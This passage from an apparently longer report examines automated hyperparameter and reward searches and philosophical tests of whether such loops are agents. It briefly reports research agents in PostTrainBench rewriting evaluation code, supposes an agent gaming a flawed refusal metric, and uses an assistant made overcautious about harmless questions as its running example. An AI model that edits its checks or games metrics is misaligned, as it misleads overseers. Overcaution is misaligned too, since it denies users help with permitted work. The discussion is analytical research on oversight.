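Here *E* is an environment drawn at random from those the learner may face, and *h* is the history that results when the learner acts in *E* and learns from *R*. The designer scores each history with *F* and averages the scores over environments, and *R*\* is the reward function with the highest average. Hyperparameter search has the same nested structure, with *F* as the metric and *R* as the hyperparameter setting.

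A small example shows why using *F* as the learner's reward can fail to produce a high *F*. An animal lives for 60 steps and at each step either eats or drinks. It starts thirsty. Eating works only when it isn't thirsty, and a drink prevents thirst for only the next step. *F* is the number of meals. The animal has learned the immediate reward for each action, always takes the action with the higher reward, and tosses a coin when the rewards are equal.

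| Reward for a meal | Reward for a drink | What the animal does | Meals in 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Tosses a coin when thirsty, eats when not | About 20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | Drinks when thirsty, eats when not | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | Drinks all the time | 0 |

In the top row, the animal's reward is *F*. When it is thirsty, neither action brings an immediate reward, so it chooses by coin toss. It needs two tosses on average to get a drink and then one step to eat, which makes one meal every three steps. The middle row adds a small reward for drinking, which raises the rate to one meal every two steps. No reward can do better, since the animal must drink before every meal, so the middle row is an *R*\* even though drinking doesn't count toward *F*.

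The animal needs the extra reward because it can't look two steps ahead. If it could, it would drink for the sake of the next meal, and *F* would work well as its reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Jeshua Bratman (the computer scientist, not the philosopher), Singh and colleagues describe the designer's problem similarly, as a choice of which reward to build into an agent with limited computing resources.

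Singh and colleagues ran a larger version on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner, water in another, and thirst returning at random. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Many produced more meals than the best reward that depended on hunger alone, and all of these penalised the learner for being thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the learner didn't eat often enough.

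In another of their experiments, food appeared in closed boxes, but only after the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function they found rewarded the learner for opening a box, whether or not it held food. The learner therefore spent the first half of the run opening empty boxes, and could already open them when the food arrived. Later experimenters have evolved internal rewards for game-playing agents in much the same way.

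So a search can give a learner a disposition that nobody wrote down but that still serves a person's written goal. Someone watching the learner open empty boxes would see no sign of *F* in its behaviour. However, the model cannot be used to identify a mistake in *F*, because it defines success as a high *F*. The developer of run 143 made this kind of mistake when she left harmless questions out of the metric.

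### Would it act differently in a different world?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block water as well as any plug, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

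Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to step left or right, but the squares are icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse chooses right. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the opposite way.

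Kenton and colleagues then cut connections between variables to find out what the choice is for. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the mouse should stop responding to the cheese as well. A variable that still responded would not be a decision, because its response would not depend on its effects. An algorithm can use the results of such experiments to draw a diagram of which variables are decisions and what each decision aims at. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and can find out about the changes.

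Under this test, a thermostat counts as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. If somebody modified the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on operating as before, but designers who had known about the modification would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that a trained reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights usually isn't an agent, but that the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. In their view, simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

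### Four loops

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss the automated loops that tune language models, so the application below is this report's own. It considers the household assistant under two changes in four different loops.

In one change, the company switches to a new base model, and the learning rates that used to work best now ruin the training, so the settings affect the metric differently. In the other, the metric stops tracking what the developer wanted, although the scores still look as good as before. High refusal scores used to indicate that a model was good at recognising danger, but now models raise their scores only by refusing more requests of every kind.

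| Loop | Who adapts to the new base model? | Who adapts to the stale metric? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Only the rule that picks the winner | Nobody |
| Adaptive search | The search | Nobody |
| Research agent | The agent | The agent, if the purpose in its brief guides it |
| Research agent and a person who may rewrite the metric | The agent | The person, if she finds out and cares |

A fixed grid is hard to classify. It tries the same 200 settings for every base model, and only the winner changes. If the diagram contains just the chosen setting and its score, the setting changes when its effect on the score changes, so the test classifies it as a decision aimed at the metric. If the diagram also includes the 200 scores as information available to the script that chooses, the script follows the same rule as before (keep the highest), and it looks like the thermostat. The choice of diagram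 matters little, because in both cases the person who wrote the list decided in advance which settings to try.

An adaptive search is more clearly an agent. Kenton and colleagues analyse a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Its policy in the second round depends on what it won in the first. When they merge the rounds into one diagram, the diagram shows the choice of machine as a decision and the payout as its aim. A search that uses earlier scores to choose later learning rates is a bandit of this kind. After the switch of base model, it would move towards lower learning rates without anyone's help.

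But the same search does not respond when the metric goes stale and no longer matches what the developer wants. It optimizes the score, which still depends on the settings in the same way. Even if the developer came to want the opposite kind of assistant, the search would try the same settings in the same order.

A research agent can pass the test that other trained policies fail, even though its weights are also frozen, at least during the job. Like the bandit, whose code is frozen too, it makes later choices that depend on earlier results. It reads its own logs and changes its plans, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in PostTrainBench when it cut its data after a training run timed out. It can also adapt in ways that a search can't. Given a new base model, it might rewrite the training code or replace the examples, as well as lower the learning rate.

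An agent could differ most from a search when the metric is stale, because the agent's brief may say in plain English what the assistant is for. We could test this by giving two copies of the agent the same brief but different refusal tests, one sound and one on which a model can get full marks by refusing everything. If the copy with the faulty test writes some harmless questions of its own, or stops to report the problem, something close to the developer's purpose is guiding it. If it notices nothing and works as the other copy does, it is probably aiming at the score. It might also discover that refusing everything raises the score and train the model to do that. This is adaptation, but to how the agent's actions affect the metric, and the agents that rewrote PostTrainBench's evaluation code adapted in the same way.

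Adding a person who may rewrite the metric changes the diagram. If she would rewrite it after learning about the kitchen knives, then the metric is one of her decisions, and she makes it in order to get a useful assistant. The diagram now has two agents, one of which works to a target that the other sets.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a very similar arrangement, actor-critic learning, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor follows the estimates, and the critic adjusts them to match the reward that arrives. On a detailed diagram, the test identifies both as agents. When actions start to affect the world differently, only the critic responds directly, and the actor responds to the change in the critic's estimates. A coarser diagram that leaves out the estimates shows a single agent seeking reward,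 and Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate. Drawing the critic as the only agent would be a mistake, because it would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

The research agent resembles the actor in an actor-critic system, and the developer resembles the critic. Only a diagram that includes both shows a system trying to produce an assistant that will discuss wasps' nests, because the agent alone optimizes a metric and the developer alone edits a test. The resemblance is imperfect because a critic learns from every reward, while the developer may hear about her assistant only once a month.

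That difference reveals a weakness in the test. Kenton and colleagues ask what an agent would do if it knew about the change, so an engineer who would object but never sees the logs passes. To learn whether the loop is correctable, we should let the metric go stale without telling anyone and see whether anyone acts. A laboratory that pauses a training run after noticing a problem has passed this harder version, at least on that occasion.

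### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

The test so far gives a yes or a no, and the answer can depend on how variables are labelled, as it did for the fixed grid. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm needs somebody to mark certain variables as "mechanisms" but gives no criterion for what makes a variable one. They draw the mouse's situation with and without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them, although both versions represent essentially the same situation.

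They propose a graded measure instead, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat a system as having goals to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. For a single choice among *n* options it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big]$$

*U* is the goal we suspect, π is how the system actually behaves, *S* is what it observes and *D* is what it does. πᵦ is the predicted behavior of a system pursuing *U*, where β sets how reliably that system picks the better option. The formula compares the best such prediction with a random guess.

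In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of –0.50, compared with –0.69 for a coin toss, so its goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A system gets zero for any goal its actions cannot affect.

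We can do the same calculation for a search that repeatedly chooses between two settings and always takes the one with the higher score. Its goal-directedness towards the metric is 0.69 per choice. If the higher-scoring setting is the one the developer would have wanted in 80% of cases, the search also has a goal-directedness of 0.19 towards what she wanted, even though it never responded to her wishes. If the metric becomes outdated and agreement falls to 50%, this second figure drops to zero, even though the search still chooses in the same way.

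The 0.19 therefore reflects how well the metric matches her wishes under present conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour in the circumstances where it was recorded. They suggest that changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the recorded behaviour. The measure also treats reliably avoiding a result like reliably achieving it, so if the search always picked the setting she *didn't* want, its score for her goal would go back up to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues describe how to add a minus sign for such cases but leave it out for simplicity.

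The measure also depends on how hard the goal is. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues calculated that the best possible policy had a goal-directedness of 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four squares did. More policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. If nearly all of the 200 runs refuse every dangerous request, the winner's perfect refusal score is very weak evidence of what the search was aiming for.

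Most importantly, the result depends on which variables we measure. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. If we leave out the variable a system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

### Where the system ends

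Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent unavoidably depends on the reference frame used to judge it. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the full set of these choices a reference frame.

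They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball could be said to perform the action of falling, but the energy came from the ball and its operator, so where the action starts depends on which causes we include. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal, and we need some further principle to say that the description is pointless. The two diagrams of the fixed grid differ on what counts as adaptation. If any change in output counts, a fixed rule adapts whenever a new input changes its output, but if the rule itself has to change, it never adapts.

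Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground. Neither speed is more correct, but once we choose a frame the answer is a matter of fact, and we usually know which frame we need. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. We can draw the boundary around the search to predict what happens tonight when the new base model arrives, but we should include the developer to predict what the company will be selling in a year.

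Kenton and colleagues show that leaving one variable out of a diagram can change what counts as a decision or its aim. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and it either gives correct readings or doesn't. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its aim. Without the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If the diagram omits the readings instead, the designer seems to care only about producing a certain kind of thermometer.

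The research brief is a blueprint in this sense. A diagram that includes it shows a person deciding what to ask for in order to get a useful assistant. If we leave the brief out, the finished model looks like a decision aimed at usefulness, and we may credit that decision to the automated loop because nothing else remains in the diagram. Some claims that a loop has its own goals may come only from this omission.

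### Part of the system, or only its origin?

The person who wrote the metric could be counted as part of the loop, like the critic in an actor-critic system, or as someone who started it and now stands outside it, like a parent. Parents give a child many of her early aims, but nobody thinks that a forty-year-old woman and her parents are one agent.

The argument for calling the researcher an origin is that the loop can work without her. An adaptive search adapts to a new base model on its own, which is all the causal test requires. Hubinger and colleagues also place people outside the system, describing the mismatch between a training objective and what its programmers intended as a problem between the system and "the humans outside of it". They add that once training ends, a model's outputs no longer depend on the training objective. Similarly, evolution shaped the human brain by selecting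 for reproductive success, yet some people decide not to have children. We explain that decision by what those people want, and we don't treat evolution as one of the agents making it.

The phrase "together with the process that created it" also risks a regress, because it has no obvious stopping point. If the developer is part of the system because she would have written a different metric in a different world, then her teachers are part of it too, since they would have taught her differently, and so are the people who taught them. A shared aim is not enough to make the developer and the loop one agent either. Kenton and colleagues consider a game in which a robot helps a human and both pursue the same result. Their algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they regard as an error and hope to fix.

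The thermostat, though, is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks origins never matter. When the heater starts cooling the room, only the designer could respond sensibly, so if we leave her out, we leave out what made the arrangement goal-directed. A search with a stale metric is in the same position. It can deal with anything that shows up in the score, but only the developer can respond if the score itself is the problem. A child, by contrast, grows up to have wants of her own and will notice when a plan stops serving them. She can also decide that her parents were wrong, whereas nothing in a hyperparameter search could come to disagree with its metric.

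Defenders of the origin view can reply that this shows only that the search is limited. A system that can't question its goal is a simple agent but may still be a complete one. The learner that opened empty boxes couldn't question its reward either, yet it seems natural to say that it was pursuing something and that Singh and colleagues were not part of the agent.

Both sides tend to treat the developer's status as permanent, which seems to be a mistake. A toddler's parents are involved in nearly everything she does, and when a habit stops being good for her, they notice and change it. Forty years later they are still her parents and may still have opinions, but their role has changed because their corrections no longer have much effect on her.

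The developer is part of the loop as long as she would respond if the metric stopped tracking what she wanted, and her response would take effect. Otherwise she is only the loop's origin. This test also stops the regress to everyone who influenced her, because her old teachers may have influenced the metric through her but won't be rewriting it. Counting her as part of the loop doesn't make her and the research agent a single agent, since two agents can belong to one system, as an actor and a critic do.

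This account makes membership depend on something as small as whether a person reads the logs. That is no reason to reject it, since a thermostat also stops controlling the temperature when somebody cuts its wire. A better objection is that the account gives her too little credit after she leaves, because the loop is still pursuing the goal she wrote. This is why it matters who set the goal. If a merchant leaves money to ransom sailors from pirates, his trustees may follow that aim for a century after his death. The purpose is still his, but he can't change it if piracy ends.

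A loop can therefore be "wholly artificial" in the correction sense but not in the goal sense. The goal sense depends on whether a person set the loop's goal, which later events can't change, while the correction sense depends on whether a person can and would correct the loop now. Michael Bratman's planner has to come back to settle the means she left open, but a developer who delegates them to a search may never come back. If the company moves her to another project in March and nobody takes over the metric, the search will run the same code in April as it did in February, but no one left in the loop could notice that the assistant won't talk about knives.

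## Experiments with search algorithms: what people fixed and what the search settled

If nobody intervenes once a search has started, the finished model depends on what people fixed beforehand and what the search settles. Some algorithms only pick numbers from ranges that a person wrote down, while others settle what reward a learner pursues or the rule by which it learns.

### Random search

The traditional way to automate tuning is a grid. A person lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the computer tries every combination, so four hyperparameters with four values each take 256 runs. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) compared grids with a simpler method that draws every setting at random from a range and keeps the run that does best on validation data.

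"Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization" (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with grid search for small neural networks trained on eight sets of images, such as handwritten digits on distracting backgrounds and rectangles to be labeled as tall or wide. With seven hyperparameters to set, eight random runs did at least as well as earlier grid searches of about 100 runs. Random search needed fewer runs because only a few hyperparameters matter much for any one data set. Nine random runs try nine different learning rates, while a three-by-three grid tries only three. The learning rate mattered on every data set, but the importance of the other hyperparameters varied, so no single grid would have suited them all.

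The result was closer when random search was compared with careful manual tuning. Earlier researchers had tuned a more complicated type of network, with 32 hyperparameters, by combining grid search with adjustments by hand. Random search matched their results on four of seven data sets and beat them on one.

A short calculation shows how many runs random search needs. Suppose that 5% of the settings in the search space count as good. One random draw misses them with probability 0.95, and 60 independent draws all miss them with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, which is about 0.046. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

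$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{60} \approx 0.954$$

The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 60 runs are enough whether there are three or thirty. But if only the best 1% of settings will do, 60 runs have a 45% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about 300 runs.

But "the best 5%" refers only to the space that somebody specified. Bergstra and Bengio drew the learning rate from between 0.001 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 was as likely as one between 1 and 10. They also fixed the permitted network sizes, the score and the rule for stopping a run early. When they widened the space to include several ways of preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 runs instead of eight to beat the grids consistently, because many of the new options made the networks worse. With 64 runs or more, it found better networks than the narrower search had.

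The same arithmetic applies to unwanted traits. If one setting in twenty produces an assistant that won't discuss kitchen knives, a search of 60 runs has a 95% chance of training at least one such assistant. Whether the search selects one depends on the metric used to rank the runs.

### Choosing the next run, and ending the weak ones

Random search draws its sixtieth trial from the same range as its first, whatever the earlier results, while people who tune by hand look at what has worked so far. According to *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011), people can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible, but algorithms can find better settings when computer clusters allow more.

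Two of the paper's methods are forms of Bayesian optimisation. After each run, the algorithm fits a statistical model that predicts how untried settings would score and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 80, and the model predicts that setting A will almost certainly score 80.5 and that setting B is equally likely to score 75 or 83. A's expected improvement is 0.5 points. B's is 1.5, because it has an even chance of gaining three points or gaining nothing. A score of 75 wouldn't count as a loss, because the developer would still have the run that scored 80. The algorithm therefore tries B, even though B's average predicted score is only 79.

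People still choose the ranges and the metric, and they now also choose the statistical model's assumptions about how smoothly scores change between settings. The search now determines which experiment to run next.

Successive halving determines how long each run lasts. One common version keeps the best third of the runs at each stage, rather than half. It starts 81 runs with random settings and trains each for an hour. The best 27 continue until hour 3, the best nine until hour 9, the best three until hour 27, and the best one until hour 81. The search takes 297 hours of training, whereas training all 81 runs for 81 hours each would take 6,561.

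The saving depends on early scores predicting later ones well. The search stops a slow-starting run after an hour, so nobody finds out whether it would have ended well. Hyperband, a later method, reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with fewer runs and longer first rounds. With either method, people choose how many runs to stop and when, and the search determines which models are left for people to try.

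### Population-based training

Population-based training also stops weak runs, but it replaces them with copies of stronger ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle of four steps. Each run in a population trains for a while with its own hyperparameters (train), and the algorithm scores it on the metric (evaluate). If the score is poor, the algorithm replaces the run's weights and hyperparameters with those of a better run (exploit). It then changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, for instance by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2 (explore), and training continues.

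The table below follows four runs through two rounds, with invented numbers. After each round, the worst run copies the best.

| Run | Learning rate, round 1 | Score | Learning rate, round 2 | Score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 52 | 0.001 | 60 | Copies D, then tries 0.0064 |
| B | 0.003 | 58 | 0.003 | 67 | Continues |
| C | 0.010 | 61 | 0.010 | 66 | Continues |
| D | 0.030 | 40 | 0.008 | 69 | Continues |

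After round 1, D has the lowest score, so it replaces its weights and learning rate with C's. It then multiplies C's rate of 0.010 by 0.8 and continues training at 0.008. At the end of round 2, D is in the lead and A is last, so A copies D. Three of the four models (A, C and D) now descend from the weights C had after round 1. The leading model trained first at 0.010 and then at 0.008, a schedule no one specified in advance.

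On 15 game levels in a three-dimensional simulator, the best agent from a population of 40 averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best agent from a random search of the same size. The average rose from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, but only from 36% to 39% on the strategy game StarCraft II. English-to-German translation was a harder test, because the baseline model's settings had already been extensively tuned by hand and by Bayesian optimisation. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

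In the translation experiment, the search's learning rate started small, jumped and then gradually fell, much as in the schedule people had worked out by hand. A search can therefore make roughly the same decision people would have made, in which case automating the decision makes little difference to the model.

The metric has more influence here than in random search, where it is applied only once, at the end. Each translation run trained for 400,000 steps and was compared with others every 2,000 steps, about 200 times in all. Unlike the admission test in Sober's example, selection here also shapes the models, because other runs start their next round from the winner's weights. If the developer of the household assistant had used this method, her metric could have favoured overcaution many times, with each round building on the last.

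Frequent selection has another drawback, which Dalibard and Jaderberg call greed in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). Lowering the learning rate usually improves a network's score at once, but good schedules keep the rate high for much of training. Population-based training responds to the immediate gain and lowers the rate too soon. In the invented example, D may have overtaken C for this reason. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, networks trained on schedules that population-based training found were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a schedule that people had tuned.

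Dalibard and Jaderberg fixed the search by dividing the population into groups and judging some of them by how fast their networks improve instead of how well they currently perform. Their stated assumption is that, of two networks with similar scores and training settings, the one improving faster will end up better. People diagnosed the fault and devised the correction, and with it the search reached 76.5%, about as good as the hand-tuned schedule.

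Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) worked on reducing the cost in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*. They point out that the random changes in the explore step work well only in large populations, which can be too expensive for small and medium-sized laboratories. They extended a version that chooses the new settings with a statistical model, as in Bayesian optimisation, so that it could also choose between distinct options, such as different ways of distorting the training images.

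### Evolving the reward

A search that chooses rewards comes closer to deciding a model's dispositions than one that chooses learning rates, because a reward has much more to do with what the model learns to do, while a learning rate mostly affects how well it learns.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two spend five minutes trying to steal each other's flag, and the team with more captures wins. A player takes 4,500 actions in a game, and agents whose only reward was the final win, loss or draw learned nothing.

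The researchers therefore listed 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent, and losing a flag to the other side. They decided whether each event was good or bad and drew the initial size of its reward at random, between 0.1 and 10. Population-based training then adjusted these sizes, the learning rate and other settings in a population of 30 agents. Winning corresponded to *F* in Singh and colleagues' model, and the 13 rewards made up *R*.

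Each time an agent copied a better one, every copied value had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. A 20% change cannot flip a value's sign, so the signs that people chose lasted through all 450,000 games, and an agent could never be rewarded for losing its own flag. The sizes did change. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponents' capture both doubled.

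The agents' play also changed during training. Midway through, they often followed a teammate, but they later mostly stopped. Towards the end they spent more time defending their own base, which fits the heavier penalty for losing a flag. Nobody had asked for this defensive style, or for Singh and colleagues' learner to open empty boxes.

A pair of the finished agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people experienced in such games. Two professional games testers practised against a pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games. Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better aim, but they won more often than people even when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level.

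These results don't show how much the evolved rewards contributed, because the agents also had a new kind of memory and other improvements. The clearest evidence is a comparison between two populations that differed only in their rewards. One used the game's standard points, such as six for capturing a flag and one for picking it up, while the other evolved its own rewards. In a test without opponents, agents from the standard-points population averaged 14 flags a match, and agents from the evolved-rewards population averaged 23.

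People had still chosen the list of events, and an agent could not evolve a reward for anything that wasn't on it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used no such list. It gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, the source code of a robot simulation and a brief description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, each a short computer program. A learning algorithm trained the simulated robot with each candidate, and a fitness score measured how well the robot then did the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds and was repeated five times, for up to 400 candidates per task.

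One task required a robot hand to turn an object to a target position. The first candidate reward function rewarded the hand for getting the object closer to that position and included a term for the distance between the fingertips and the object. Later versions changed how steeply the reward rose near the target, rewrote the distance term and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. People can make all these changes by hand, and usually do. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than optimal.

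Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts, the researchers who had designed the tasks, on 24 of 29 tasks. Ma and colleagues trained every robot with settings that suited the experts' rewards, which if anything put Eureka at a disadvantage. But people had written both the task descriptions and the fitness scores. On 20 of the tasks the score recorded only whether the robot had succeeded, so a robot that succeeded in an alarming way would have received full marks. Ma and colleagues also tested a version in which people described what they disliked about a robot's movements and GPT-4 revised the reward. This allowed people to correct the search and ask for things they couldn't easily score.

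People also influenced Eureka less deliberately. GPT-4 had learned to program from code that people wrote, and the rewards it produced looked much like theirs, with a term for progress, a term for staying close and a penalty for excess. A random search over programs would have had no such tendency. The programmers whose code GPT-4 learned from didn't intend this influence, since they weren't thinking of Ma and colleagues' robot hand. A search can therefore reflect human practice even where nobody gave it instructions. The same applies to research agents that now write reward functions during ordinary fine-tuning, as some did in PostTrainBench.

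### Searching for the learning rule

Everything so far takes the learning algorithm as given, but in *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to find one from scratch. They worried that if people supplied sophisticated components, the search would favour the kinds of algorithm people already know. They therefore gave it only 65 basic operations of the sort taught by the end of high school, such as adding numbers or multiplying a vector by a number. They deliberately left out derivatives, which ordinary training uses to work out how to adjust each weight.

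Each candidate algorithm is a program with three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the answers. All the programs start empty. In each cycle, the search picks a few programs at random, copies the best one and alters the copy by adding or removing an instruction, changing what an instruction acts on or scrambling a whole part. The altered copy then replaces the oldest program in the population. Good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion even for a trivial task, so the researchers tested thousands of programs per second on each of hundreds of processors for five days.

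The search found small neural networks trained by what amounts to backpropagation, the standard method, which traces errors back through the network to see how each weight contributed. On simple image tasks, it then found programs that did better than a small network with standard training. These programs used several techniques that researchers had already invented. When Real and colleagues gave the search an existing algorithm to improve and very little data, it added something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them.

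This is impressive, but the researchers contributed more than it may seem. In the experiment that produced backpropagation, they generated the training examples with other neural networks, which made a neural network a natural solution. They moved to photographs partly to reduce that bias. Their template also contained the basic idea of learning from labelled examples. The predicting part has no access to the right answer, the learning part does, and the two take turns. The search could fill in the template but couldn't replace it with, say, an algorithm that chooses its next training example.

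AutoML-Zero's programs were small and competed with simple networks. By 2025 a learning rule found by machine could beat the best human-designed ones, at least in games. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network as the learning rule. It takes in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets towards which the agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions. An outer loop modifies the rule to increase the reward collected by a population of agents playing many different games. The finished rule outperformed all existing rules on the standard set of Atari games, and several leading rules on benchmarks not used in the search.

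Some of the agents' predictions had no fixed meaning at the start, so the search settled part of what the agents learned to predict as well as how they learned it. People decided very little of what an ordinary reinforcement learning textbook covers. They chose the games, the general form of the rule and the aim of getting more reward, and other people had designed the games' scoring systems. While it ran, the search was therefore almost wholly artificial in the step sense, but it was no more artificial in the goal sense than a random search over learning rates.

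Letting a search choose the learning rule may still make a model's dispositions harder to predict. Researchers have years of experience with how a given reward tends to go wrong under a familiar rule, and they would have to learn this again for a new one.

### How much of the best score is luck

Most of these searches keep whatever scored best, and a high score is partly luck. Even if 100 runs were equally good, their measured scores would differ because each run happens to get some questions right and others wrong. For example, on a test of 3,600 questions, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points if every run had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and the runs made their mistakes independently.

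If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

$$2.51 \times 0.5 \approx 1.25 \text{ points}$$

If all runs are equally good, any particular run has only about a 0.6% chance of beating the average by 1.25 points, but with 100 runs there is a 46% chance that at least one will. That run would look clearly better than the rest, but its advantage would vanish on a fresh test. The winner's apparent advantage over the average grows slowly with the size of the search, from 0.77 points for the best of ten runs to 1.62 points for the best of 1,000.

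Real runs do differ in quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 100 will score about 1.8 points above average, and about half of that gap will be real. Selection is then worth doing, but the winning score overstates the gain.

Careful experimenters allow for this. When several settings had nearly equal validation scores, Bergstra and Bengio averaged the test scores of all the candidates, weighting each by the probability that it was really the best, instead of reporting only the apparent winner's score. Real and colleagues searched on one set of tasks, chose the final program on another and kept a third set of images for the last evaluation.

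A lucky run can also learn something useful. Jaderberg and colleagues noticed that when one of their game-playing agents happened to explore well, population-based training quickly copied its weights to other runs. Such an agent may have found a good route through a maze by chance, but it has still learned the route. If an agent scored well only because its test games were easy, it has learned nothing extra, and copying it wastes the weights it replaces. To reduce this risk, one of their selection rules compares two agents' last ten games and copies the better agent only if the difference is statistically significant.

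The winning run can also have dispositions that the search didn't select for. Suppose ten of the 100 equally good runs are overcautious, and caution has no effect on the score. The company then has a one in ten chance of ending up with an overcautious assistant. No person intended that result and the metric didn't favour it, so no purpose in the composite explains it. Runs with identical settings can differ in this way because of their random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the examples. Running a bigger search doesn't remove this element of chance. The developer can remove it only by measuring caution and making it count in the selection.

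### When the range decides the conclusion

Developers also use searches to learn lessons that can outlast any one model, such as which of two training methods is better. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that developers may conclude that method J beats method K if they search one part of the hyperparameter space, and the opposite if they search another.

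Suppose J works best at learning rates near 0.001 and K at rates near 0.1. A team that searches between 0.0001 and 0.01 will find that J is better, while a team that searches between 0.01 and 1 will prefer K. With 60 random trials, each team has a 95% chance of hitting the best 5% of its own range. Both teams' arithmetic is correct, and both may have chosen their ranges in good faith, perhaps by copying them from earlier work.

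Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to treat the choice of search space as part of the argument for their conclusion. They describe a modified random search which guarantees that, within a stated computing budget, a different choice of search could not have led to the opposite conclusion. Like any other search result, this guarantee still depends on someone deciding which alternatives count.

The same problem could arise with dispositions. Suppose the company compares all 200 of its household assistants and finds that the cautious ones have more knowledge than the relaxed ones. It might conclude that caution and knowledge go together, and write the next brief on that basis. But if every run used the same refusal examples, and only the learning rate and the length of training varied, longer training may have increased both. A search that also varied the examples might have found an assistant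 with just as much knowledge that would readily discuss wasps' nests.

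## Experiments and case studies with research agents: what happens when people step back

A research agent that rewrites the training code has no list of permitted options, so we can't use one to see which choices people left open. To see what people still contribute, we have to look at what else they give the agent, such as the score, the rules of the loop and the instructions, and at what they do while it runs.

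### Three files and a five-minute limit

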